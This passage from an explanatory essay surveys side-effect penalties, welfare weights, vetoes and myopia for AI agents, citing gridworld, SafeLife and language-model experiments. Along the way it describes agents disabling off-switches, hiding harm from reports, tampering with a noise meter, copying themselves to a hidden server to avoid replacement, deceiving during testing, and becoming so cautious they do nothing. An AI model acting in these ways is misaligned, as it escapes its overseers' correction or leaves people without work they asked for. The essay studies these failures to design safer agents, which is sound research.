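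In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random. Random goals can work because different goals often depend on the same things. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with making anything that requires it. If the ability to pursue one goal rises and falls with the ability to pursue most others, protecting a few random goals also protects the one the designers failed to specify.

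The vertical bars in the formula mean that gains in ability count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent about to be shut down can achieve none of its auxiliary goals, so avoiding shutdown increases its abilities, which a penalty on losses alone would not count. Krakovna and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that the agent also becomes reluctant to improve things. Mending the vase would raise the auxiliary value from 4 to 10 and incur the same penalty as breaking it.

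The fourth method gives an agent a bonus for preserving its ability to carry out tasks that someone might assign later. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that designers no longer need to define side effects, because a side effect is whatever makes those tasks harder. They still have to decide which future tasks count and how likely each one is, which the paper suggests learning from human feedback.

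### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the choice of measure. The starting state is the simplest baseline, but it penalizes the agent for every change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt.

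The inaction baseline avoids such interference by using the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to stop her. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

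Stepwise inaction compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for the rescue once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by undoing it. However, this baseline fails to penalize delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing.

Turner and colleagues use an example to calculate how much such a comparison can miss. An agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it does nothing in the first step, it can still disable the switch in the second, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. The full loss from being switched off is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.996. The remedy is to simulate both branches forward, with the agent doing nothing after the first step, and compare the outcomes.

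Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver does nothing. Because the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* reports that its bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere with other people's changes, but leaves open whether this also holds in environments that involve chance.

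### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Researchers first tried these penalties in gridworlds, simulated worlds with a few dozen states. In 2019, Turner and colleagues used five tests of whether an agent would avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The planning agents in the table had a perfect model of their world and looked nine steps ahead.

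| Agent | Baseline | What it penalizes | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | inaction | losses | off-switch, vase |
| Attainable utility | starting state | all changes | off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility | inaction | all changes | vase |
| Attainable utility | stepwise inaction | losses | off-switch |
| Attainable utility | stepwise inaction | all changes | none |

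Which tests a penalty fails depends on its baseline and on whether it counts gains. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same settings as the last row, so the table is little evidence for using random goals rather than reachable states. A separate result does support random goals, because five of them were enough to protect the crate. A version that learned by trial and error, without a model of its world, still failed the off-switch test, because it could not simulate the delayed effect.

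SafeLife, a set of puzzles that Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released in 2019, was a much harder test. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent gets reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, but green cells don't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the final pattern of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent.

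Comparing reachability between all pairs of states is impractical when there are billions of them. Turner and colleagues instead used a single auxiliary goal, produced by a small neural network trained to compress random views of the game into one number. On the four tasks, side effects fell to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of their level under the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The agent earned more reward than the unpenalized one on two tasks, about the same on one and less on the other.

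A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state did better on side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the static tasks. But in the task where new cells kept appearing by themselves, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation gave worse results with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, and the researchers could not explain why. With a high enough $\lambda$, its agent stopped moving.

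These agents were trained from scratch on one game and, in the main comparison, tested on the levels they had trained on. Operators today usually change a language-model agent's behaviour with a prompt instead of a new reward function.

### A penalty for two coding agents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a side-effect penalty on language models. Two agents work in a shared code repository, each on its own tasks, and each can edit only the files it owns. An agent that needs a change in the other's file must ask a reviewer. When the reviewer stops responding, the file's owner often makes the change for the other agent, although neither is rewarded for helping the other.

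Some favours harm an absent team whose software uses the same file. In one task, a service needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but the shared limit is 100. Raising the shared limit solves the problem but changes the limit for everyone else. Giving the service its own limit solves it without harming anyone. The researchers checked that every such task had a safe solution.

The researchers added the penalty as a rule in the prompt. Each agent earned 10 points for every test its own work passed, and now both agents also lost 10 points for every one of the absent teams' tests that failed. A running record showed them what they had lost so far. The penalty involved no training, and the researchers tried it with only one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, on 200 tasks per condition.

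| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours (approx.) | Safe favours (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Feedback that identifies the cause, no penalty | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the penalty made cooperation safer partly because agents cooperated less. The counts in the last two columns, calculated from their percentages, are more encouraging. Harmful favours halved, while safe ones rose from about 87 to 107, so agents mostly seem to have switched to safer solutions. Some became too cautious, however. In one task, an owner made a harmless change when there was no penalty, but only voiced approval when there was one, and the requester kept writing to the absent reviewer.

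The last row casts doubt on how much the point penalty reduced harm. Agents in that condition lost no points for harm, but they learned after each task which edit had broken the other team's software. They did about as little harm as the penalized agents and helped more often. Much of the original harm therefore probably came from ignorance rather than indifference, since by default the agents never found out about it. But the prompt also included an instruction to take reported failures into account, which may explain part of the improvement.

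Other measures worked better than either. In a smaller run where the reviewer was available throughout, favours disappeared and requesters succeeded in 93% of tasks. Even without a penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in at most 1.4% of its favours, because it usually found the safe solution itself.

### Adjusting the weight during use

In all these methods someone has to choose the weight of the penalty. If the weight is too low, the agent does harm, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. Their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

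$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where $U$ is the agent's own score for the action and $a_0$ is a cautious default action. The $q_i$ are scores from $N$ overseers, which can be smaller language models, and take the place of the auxiliary goals. After each step, the weight changes according to

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, a step with maximum harm raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01.

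The rule comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how situations arise. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps and rearranging gives

$$\text{average harm}=\alpha+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

Once the weight reaches some finite value, the agent always picks the default action, which by assumption does no harm, so the weight can't rise much further. This limits the fraction's numerator while its denominator keeps growing, so average harm ends up at $\alpha$ or below.

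Overman and Bayati tried the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which players can lie, steal and kill to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored one concern, such as honesty or harm to others. With a target of 10%, violations in one game fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, and the player kept 76% of its reward. But the weight depended on quick, accurate reports of harm. Another call to Sonnet supplied these at every step of the games, but the plant's operator may not hear about the solvent for twenty years.

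A tolerated rate of harm also lets an agent be less careful when there is little to harm. Overman and Bayati compared their agent with attainable utility preservation at a fixed weight, in a simulated landscape where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. In sample runs of 70 steps, their agent did less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), because its penalty weight fell when there were few animals to harm. It also explored nearly twice as much ground in winter, which they consider a fair trade-off. Over both runs, though, it did slightly more harm (116 against 107), and the controller that adjusted its weight counted only whether a step harmed any animals, not how many.

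Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that skipped the plant's valve test every year would cause an explosion in about 0.1% of years, which is well within a target of 1%.

### Whose options?

The main objection to relative reachability and attainable utility preservation is that they protect what the agent can do, which may have little connection to anyone's welfare. Suppose the plant agent runs the loud machines tonight. Tomorrow it can still do everything it could have done otherwise, so none of its auxiliary values need change, and the penalty is then zero at any $\lambda$, although the neighbours have lost 15. Or suppose the agent locks a gate on a footpath and keeps the code. It can reopen the gate at any time, so it has lost almost none of its own options, but the neighbours can no longer use the path.

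The penalty does cover an explosion, which would destroy the agent's options along with everything else. But if an explosion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cut an auxiliary value from 10 to 0, the expected change is only 0.01. To outweigh the saving of 10, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 1,000. At that weight, the agent would also turn down a gain of 2 that changed an auxiliary value by more than 0.002, so it would hardly do anything.

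Random goals did protect things the agent had no reason to value, including a person in one gridworld. But that person vanished from the grid when the agent touched them, which is the kind of permanent change the method detects. It may not detect a harm such as a lost night's sleep, which doesn't remove the person. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an agent's distant effects may not appear in its auxiliary values, and that their method does not model other agents.

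The objection is weaker when the aim is to keep the agent correctable. Designers need intact equipment and a working off-switch to correct a mistake, and an agent that preserves its own options will often preserve those too.

A better reply is to choose the auxiliary goals deliberately. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent could first learn to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets, and then pay a penalty whenever it interfered with any of these. Krakovna and colleagues proposed giving more weight to states that people care about. Designers would have to name what matters, but one goal such as a clean floor covers paint, oil and broken glass, so the list would be far shorter than a list of side effects. (Going one step further, they could put other agents' welfare into the reward itself.)

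Both experiments with language models used this approach. Choudhury and colleagues penalized failures in the absent teams' tests, and Overman and Bayati's overseers scored honesty and harm to others in MACHIAVELLI. Neither penalty depended on what the agent could still do, so their success is not evidence that protecting an agent's options protects bystanders. An overseer that scored noise at night could protect the plant's neighbours, but only if the designer thought of the neighbours when choosing the overseers.

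## Can a utility function include other people and the future?

The most direct way to protect the plant's neighbours is to put their payoff into the agent's utility function, multiplied by a weight $w$:

$$U=\text{operator's payoff}+w\times\text{neighbours' payoff}$$

Running the loud machines at night saves the operator 10 but harms the neighbours by 15. If the agent gives the neighbours' harm a weight of $w$, running the machines at night scores $10-15w$, so the agent refuses once $w$ exceeds 2/3.

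A weight of 1 gives the same answer as adding up everyone's gains and losses. With a weight of 0.7, and a loss of 15 to the neighbours, the agent turns down a saving of 10 but accepts a saving of 11, although the total is then −4. With a weight of 2, it turns down a saving of 10 even when the neighbours would lose only 6.

If the harm comes late, the weight on other people is multiplied by the discount for delay. Suppose the solvent reaches the neighbours' wells, so that they bear the loss of 40 in twenty years. At a discount rate of 2% a year, the loss counts as 26.9 today, and the agent cleans the tanks properly if $w$ is above 0.37. At 10% the loss counts as 5.9, and even an agent that values the neighbours as highly as its operator lets the solvent seep. (Giving an agent a stake in the distant future also has dangers of its own.)

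### Charging for the harm

A tax or damages award of 15 for night running also stops an agent that counts only the operator's money, without changing the agent's values.

A tax is due whenever the machines run, but under liability the neighbours have to prove the harm first. If they succeed with probability $q$, the expected payment is $15q$, and the agent stops only if $q$ is above 2/3. If they succeed a third of the time, liability restrains the agent as much as a weight of 1/3 does. The court can make up for this by raising the damages to $15/q$, which is 45 when $q$ is 1/3.

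Larger damages don't help if nobody can trace the harm. The noise has one obvious source, but someone who finds solvent in a well after twenty years may not be able to tell which of the site's owners spilled it. A charge also does too little to restrain a company that can't pay it. An AI agent usually owns nothing, so the charge has to fall on its principal, and it affects the agent's choices only if the agent's objective includes the principal's money.

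Charges also give the agent a reason to hide the harm. An agent taxed on noise could save its operator 15 by disabling the noise meter. An agent whose utility function includes the neighbours' sleep gains nothing from disabling it, because that doesn't help them sleep.

Language models seem to respond to rewards and penalties. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested how models share out resources under several additions to the system prompt. Promising rewards for equal shares and threatening penalties for unequal ones changed the allocations more than appealing to fairness did. But these rewards and penalties were only sentences in a prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a fine that its operator pays months later.

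### Counting those who come afterwards

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent a reward for the future it leaves to others. The agent first completes its own task. Other agents then act in whatever state it has left behind. Its reward is

$$r'(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if the task continues}\\[2pt] \alpha_1 r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s') & \text{if the task ends in } s'\end{cases}$$

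Here $r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Each function $V$ is a guess at the total reward somebody else can expect from a given state, and $P(V)$ is the probability that the guess is right. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ "caring coefficients". The agent is selfish if $\alpha_2=0$ and ignores its own reward if $\alpha_1=0$.

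Unlike attainable utility preservation, this reward also accounts for the locked footpath, because locking the gate lowers the value of the final state to everyone who walks there.

The researchers tested the method in a small simulated workshop. Each agent has to collect wood and a hammer, unlock a factory, make a box and leave. There is only one key, so an agent that leaves with it prevents the next one from finishing. In one experiment, both agents worked at the same time. The second followed fixed rules, and the first received a share of the second's reward at every step.

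| Weight on the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent 1 unit worse off and the second 90 units better off, so the first agent will return it if it gives the second agent's outcome any weight above 1/90. Most of the damage in this example came from giving the second agent no weight at all, and a very small weight removed it. Raising the weight above 1 only moved 8 units from one agent to the other.

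An agent that gives others too much weight can make matters worse. When the agents worked one after the other, a first agent with a high weight carried extra wood and a hammer to the factory for its successor, although the successor would have lost no more by fetching them itself. In another example, three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to one of them, who loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. An agent that gives her a weight of 1 goes around the garden. With a weight of 10, it loses 50 by building a fence, which also forces the third agent to take a detour. The fence saves the gardener 20, which the agent counts as 200. With the detour included, the three agents together are worse off by more than 30.

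Alamdari and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the guesses about other people's futures. Suppose an agent can choose where to leave a doll that several others want to play with. If it maximizes their average value, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximizes the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. If it counts only losses relative to the starting state, it leaves the doll where it was.

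Alamdari and colleagues point out a loophole in the method. The agent counts other people's losses only when its own task ends, so it may prefer never to finish. Suppose that each step gives the agent a reward of $-1$, that the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and that the next agent will lose 150 whatever happens. If the first agent never finishes, its discounted losses total 100, whereas finishing promptly adds almost 150 to its losses. The paper proves that the agent will always finish if finishing is possible, every step has a negative reward and there is no discounting. Another limitation is that in most real tasks, other people start to act before the agent has finished.

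A harder limitation is that the agent needs to know what other people value. The researchers could calculate this in the workshop, but they did not try to work out how to find realistic value functions. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, and warn that a mistaken estimate could harm the people it was meant to help. They add that someone could deliberately set a caring coefficient to make an agent work against others.

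### Dislike of inequality

Economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that many people care about how their payoff compares with other people's. In a group of $N$, they wrote a person's utility as

$$U_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0)-\frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

Here $r_i$ is the person's own payoff. The $\alpha_i$ term lowers utility when others have more, which resembles envy, and the $\beta_i$ term lowers it when others have less, which resembles guilt.

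Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built these terms into learning agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). The agents earn rewards at different times, so each one compares running totals in which older rewards count for less. Groups of five agents played two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped bare. Ordinary selfish agents did badly in both games.

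Guilt worked best in Cleanup, where two of the five guilty agents regularly did the cleaning. Envy worked best in Harvest, because envious agents fined players who took too much. A single envious agent was enough to keep the orchard alive, but each fine reduced the punished player's reward by 50 and the punisher's by 1, and the group lost much of its reward to fines.

Part of the benefit came from timing. An agent that strips a patch of apples may not suffer until much later, and may never learn that its own action was the cause. But guilt or envy arises as soon as one agent gets ahead of the others. When the researchers delayed this signal, the benefit disappeared. Concern about others can therefore partly replace foresight, at least when the same action causes both the short-term gain and the long-term damage.

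The guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only if nearly all agents had it. The agents also had to see each other's rewards, a requirement that *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) seeks to remove. Guilt can also reduce the total payoff. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), agents with a guilt penalty adjusted to data from people chose a safe option over a risky one in 45.9% of rounds, compared with 48.4% for people, but agents without guilt had the highest combined reward.

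An agent can dislike inequality without caring about others. If the plant's neighbours were much richer than its operator, an envious agent would count their lost sleep as a benefit because it narrows the gap. A guilty agent would ignore the loss because the neighbours would still be richer. Giving bystanders' welfare a plain weight in the utility function is safer.

### Harm that no gain can outweigh

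Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain can justify any harm. An agent with $w=1$ will keep the neighbours awake if this saves 20, and an operator taxed 15 for the noise will pay the tax and do the same. Most economists would recommend this for noise, but many people would not accept the same reasoning about killing someone.

Designers can instead rank the objectives. The agent first maximises the most important objective, then uses the second only to choose among actions that tie on the first. Researchers call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words by their first letter and use the second only to order words that share the first. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning methods for such orderings, proved that the methods converge to the right behaviour, and used them to impose safety constraints.

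The drawback of these orderings is that the slightest gain in the first objective outranks any gain in the second, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes. At the plant, one more inspection would almost always lower the risk of an explosion a little, so an agent that put safety first would keep inspecting and never produce anything.

A threshold can prevent this. The agent might have to keep the yearly risk below 1 in 100,000 and could then pursue profit. But such agents are harder to train, because the standard equation for breaking a long problem into single steps no longer applies. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that earlier methods had no theoretical guarantees and sometimes failed to reach their goal. The paper proposes fixes that help in many cases.

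*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) combines a priority with foresight. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested giving AI something like a mother's care for her child. In Balogh's simulation, people ask an agent for water and must get it within two steps. The agent can serve them, replace poisoned water, or earn reward from a task of its own.

Balogh first shows why a fixed penalty may fail. If serving someone gives the agent a reward of 3 and neglecting them carries a penalty of $c$, the agent will neglect them whenever its own task gives a reward above $3+c$. A penalty of 1,000 therefore stops working once that reward exceeds 1,003. A penalty is enough only if the agent's own values have a known limit. If they always lie between $-M$ and $M$, the penalty must be larger than $2M$.

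He therefore uses a veto. Every action gets a grade based on the worst harm that may follow even if the agent does its best from then on. The grade is 1 if the agent can rule out harm, 0.2 if somebody may go without water and 0 if somebody may be poisoned. The agent may choose only actions with a grade of at least 0.5, or those with the highest grade if none reaches 0.5. It chooses among the permitted actions based on its own reward.

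The grade has to cover later steps as well as the present one. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, an agent that spends one step on its own task harms nobody in that step, but it no longer has time to replace the water and serve it. Balogh compared several rules in this world and a similar one about harmful speech, over 162 starting situations.

| Rule | Episodes with avoidable harm | Agent's average own reward |
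|---|---|---|
| No veto | 144 | 68.67 |
| Veto based on immediate harm | 18 | 35.52 |
| Veto based on future harm | 0 | 22.73 |

A trained network reproduced the results in the last row without using the exact model at each step. Avoiding all avoidable harm reduced the reward by two-thirds, although this loss depends on how much reward the agent's own task gives.

Balogh also tested agents that could hide harm. An agent that had learned its grades from reports hid what it did on nearly every step. It caused 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while the reports showed none. An agent that learned from what happened to people caused only the unavoidable harm. Even that agent would fail if it could tamper with its observations of people's condition more than the test allowed.

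The guarantees hold in a small, fully described world where people supply the list of harms, the model of consequences is correct, and the agent cannot alter the veto. When Balogh let two people ask for water at once, the old grades allowed unsafe actions because they had no category for a second request.

The veto would also work badly at the plant, because it depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If an explosion is possible whatever the agent does, every action gets the lowest grade. Since no action grades higher than another, the veto permits them all, and the agent skips the valve test to save 10. A limit on the probability of an explosion would suit the plant better, with ordinary weights for noise and other harms that people are willing to trade off.

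### Would a selfish agent choose to care?

So far a designer or a court has had to make the agent take account of others. Some theorists argue that a capable selfish agent might change its own utility function so that others would trust it. This is surprising because an agent judges any change by its present goals, and an agent that wants only paperclips will normally expect fewer of them if it starts wanting something else.

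A promise can be an exception, because an agent may gain by changing its utility function so that others trust it. Suppose Alice's help is worth 10 to the agent, which promises her 4 in return. Once she has helped, a selfish agent does better by keeping the 4. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the agent gets nothing. If the agent visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, it will give her the 4, and Alice can rely on this. The agent then gains 6 as measured by its original utility function. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, described a related case in 2008, in which an agent gives itself a taste for revenge so that others believe its threats.

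The same reasoning can extend to other people's welfare. The paperclip agent might give weight to its programmers' interests so that they don't switch it off, and then to everyone's interests so that nobody else does. Two agents with different goals might each adopt half of the other's goals if both expect to achieve more together than apart.

For this to work, others must be able to see the change. Nobody can currently read a utility function from a neural network's weights, and behavior is an unreliable guide to it. In HarvestBench, an observer who had seen only one of the two briefings would have drawn the wrong conclusion about most models. Partners would also have to rule out that the agent is only pretending to change, which would benefit it more than changing, or that it has hidden a mechanism that later restores its old goals. Capable agents might therefore want to make their goals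 easy to verify, but they would still need a method for doing so.

The other premise is that the agent needs something from those it starts to care about. Like retaliation in repeated games, this applies to neighbours who can sue or oppose a permit, but not to animals or future people. An agent that became far stronger than everyone else would no longer need anyone's trust. The argument therefore gives reason to expect concern for useful partners, but little reason to expect it for the bystanders who most need protection.

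It also doesn't favour kindness in particular. An agent that has to split $100 with someone may do best by making itself unable to accept less than $80. If many agents compete for the means to survive, each may have to replace nearly all its original goals with whatever utility function wins the most resources.

In a more practical version, a town might license the plant only if independent auditors confirm that the scheduling agent gives weight to the neighbours' interests. The operator would then have a selfish reason to install such an agent. The audit would still have to work, but the town can test the agent in simulated cases and withdraw the licence if the agent misbehaves.

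### Whose welfare, and on what scale?

Someone has to decide whose interests the utility function includes. The night shift may harm the neighbours but provide jobs for people in the next town, and a single weight on "others" hides this conflict. A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), suggests separate weights for individuals or groups. Designers could also give more weight to whoever is worse off, or let the members of a group vote on what the agent should value on their behalf.

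These formulas don't establish who has the right to choose the weights. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that combining people's views is legitimate only under certain social conditions, and proposes structured deliberation and a record of where each view came from. That is fair, but leaving the weights undecided is no more legitimate. An agent whose utility function omits the neighbours gives them a weight of zero, which somebody either chose or failed to think about. In the earlier content recommender example, even a tenth of the correct weight gave a better result than zero.

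Comparing people's welfare is harder. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by 100 doesn't change her preferences, but it makes her count a hundred times as much when everyone's utilities are added up. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that this problem may be hard to correct by adjusting the caring coefficients.

One way to compare people's utilities is to set each person's worst possible outcome to 0 and their best to 1. If the only choice is whether to run noisy machines tonight, a neighbour who finds the noise mildly annoying then counts as much as one with a heart condition. Measuring harm by what people would pay to avoid it gives more weight to the rich. An agent that helps whoever is worst off still has to compare people to work out who that is. A rule against making anyone worse off requires no such comparison, but it would forbid almost everything a chemical plant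 does.

Courts and health services routinely compare harms to different people using rough scales. An agent could use similar scales, which would probably be good enough to show that a night's sleep for a whole street matters more than a few dollars of electricity, but not to settle close cases.

### Forecasts and paternalism

Even with the right weights, an agent can misjudge how its actions affect people. If it estimates the harm to the neighbours from night running at 9 instead of 15, it runs the machines even at $w=1$. The neighbours can complain, and the operator can then update the agent's proxy, but nobody can correct a forecast about the groundwater until the damage has happened.

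The agent could instead plan for the worst case. The worst-case rule in *Be Considerate* considers every value function with a probability above zero. If the agent saw any chance that a neighbour was dangerously sensitive to noise, it would base its decision on that possibility. This caution is sensible when a drug might be fatal, but it would make most ordinary decisions impossible.

An agent that cares about people may also interfere with their choices. The agent that builds a fence around the garden doesn't ask the gardener first, and the fence blocks the third agent's usual route. A plant agent that valued the neighbours' health might report their smoking to their doctors. The more weight an agent gives to people's welfare, the stronger its incentive to act on its own view of what is good for them.

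Alamdari and colleagues offer two partial replies. Under the rule that counts losses but not gains, the agent has no reason to improve anyone's life uninvited. They also describe a version that rewards the agent for leaving other people able to carry out their own plans. Its bonus is

$$\alpha_2\sum_{\mathcal I}P(\mathcal I)\,\mathbb 1[s'\in\mathcal I],$$

where each $\mathcal I$ is the set of states from which somebody can begin a particular activity, $P(\mathcal I)$ is the probability that they will want to, and the last factor is 1 if the final state $s'$ belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. An agent with this reward would leave the footpath open without judging whether a walk is good for anybody. However, it might not protect the neighbours' sleep, since a tired person can still start most of the activities that a rested one can.

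Asking people is often better than either rule. Suppose running at night harms the neighbours by 5 and saves the operator 10. The operator could offer them 7, and they could decide whether the money was worth the noise. If the harm is 15, they will refuse, and the agent learns that the offer was too low without having to forecast the harm. Bargaining is difficult with thousands of neighbours and impossible with people not yet born, so someone alive today has to choose the weight and make the forecast for those future people.

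## When is a short-sighted agent safer?

An agent that gives weight to the people of 2100 has a reason to protect their groundwater. It also has a reason to keep running the plant until then and to prevent anyone from changing its goals. Some researchers would therefore prefer agents that are indifferent to later events.

Their argument starts from the fact that power helps with almost any goal. Money, computing capacity and staying switched on are useful to an agent whether it wants clean soil or cheap solvent. But the benefits of power usually take time to arrive. Suppose the plant agent could hide a copy of itself on another server so that the operator can't replace it. Making the copy lowers the agent's utility by 5, and each month it stays in control raises it by 1. An agent that counts the next twenty years gains 235, while one that counts only this month loses 4 and has no reason to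 make the copy.

Deception, too, often means giving up something now for a larger gain later, as when an agent behaves well during testing so that it can do as it likes afterwards. The same argument applies to resisting correction, because an agent that does not care about next month has no reason to stop engineers from changing what it will want then.

A far-sighted agent isn't necessarily dangerous. Most people could use more money but don't rob banks, because they think it's wrong or expect to get caught. Training might similarly teach an agent never to consider harmful plans. A very capable agent could be dangerous even with a short horizon, since it might gain power and use it within an hour.

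For this purpose, a hard cut-off works better than a low discount factor. A large enough future reward can still influence an agent that discounts, but an agent with a hard cut-off gives no weight to rewards that come after it, however large they are.

### Local and time-limited goals

Designers could make an agent more like a tool by limiting its utility function in subject and place as well as in time. The plant agent's function might count only whether tonight's orders at this plant are ready by 6 a.m. Nothing that happens after 6 would change its utility, so it would have no reason to stop the operator from switching it off then.

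Limiting an agent's goals to one place improves safety less than limiting them to a short time, because the agent can still use resources from outside that place to achieve them. An agent that cares only about tonight's orders might still divert the town's electricity if this helped it finish, though the deadline rules out schemes that take longer than a night.

A local, time-limited function also omits nearly everything people care about. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an optimizer drives the omitted attributes to their minimum. The design therefore relies on people being able to correct an agent that is careless with its surroundings more easily than one that defends its own position. That seems right for noise, since the operator can change the schedule in the morning, but less so for damage that nobody can undo.

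Short-sighted agents may also be at a commercial disadvantage. Companies want to automate jobs that last for years, such as running a factory. They could divide such a job into short tasks, or have a short-sighted agent draft a long-term plan for a person to approve. But both options take staff time, and a competitor that hands the whole job to a far-sighted agent may have lower costs.

### The button

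The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates myopia, the field's term for short-sightedness, with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 in the next. An agent that always presses the button nets −9 points in each episode after the first, while an agent that never presses it gets 0.

Refusing is the better long-term policy, but losing points harms nobody, and the designers want the agent to press. They want this because an agent that gives up one point now to save ten later is willing to make the kind of trade that deception requires.

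An agent that presses may still give the next episode some weight $w$. It presses whenever $1>10w$, so an agent with a weight of 0.05 passes the test. Designers could detect smaller weights by raising the later loss. With a loss of 1,000 points, any agent with a weight above 0.001 would refuse.

The −10 could instead represent solvent in somebody's drinking water. The agent would press again because it gives no weight to the next episode. Ignoring its own later score makes it safer, but its disregard for the water is the same fault that let the plant agent pollute the soil. To correct that fault without making the agent care about its later score, designers have to count the later harm in its present score.

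An agent that cares only about its present score may still refuse to press. It might reason that the agent in the previous episode was nearly identical and so made the same choice. If both press, the present agent scores −9, and if both refrain, it scores 0. Refraining then looks better by 9 points, although the earlier choice has already been made and pressing now would add a point whatever that choice was.

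Uncertainty can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing takes 10 points from every agent after episode 1,000, and the agent doesn't know which episode it is in. It will refuse to press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of those later agents. An agent that can't tell training from real use might likewise behave deceptively in case the deception pays off immediately.

*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests looking for a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. An agent using it would never cooperate with copies of itself, never doubt which episode it was in, and never turn itself into a different sort of agent. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, meets some of these requirements. But an agent using it would have a reason to abandon it, because agents with other theories do better in many situations.

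Short-sighted training may help prevent an agent from bargaining with its past or future copies. According to *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how such training can go wrong, it normally weeds out these bargains because an agent that gives up a point to keep one scores lower in that episode. This pressure lasts only until training ends.

### Replacing future rewards with approval

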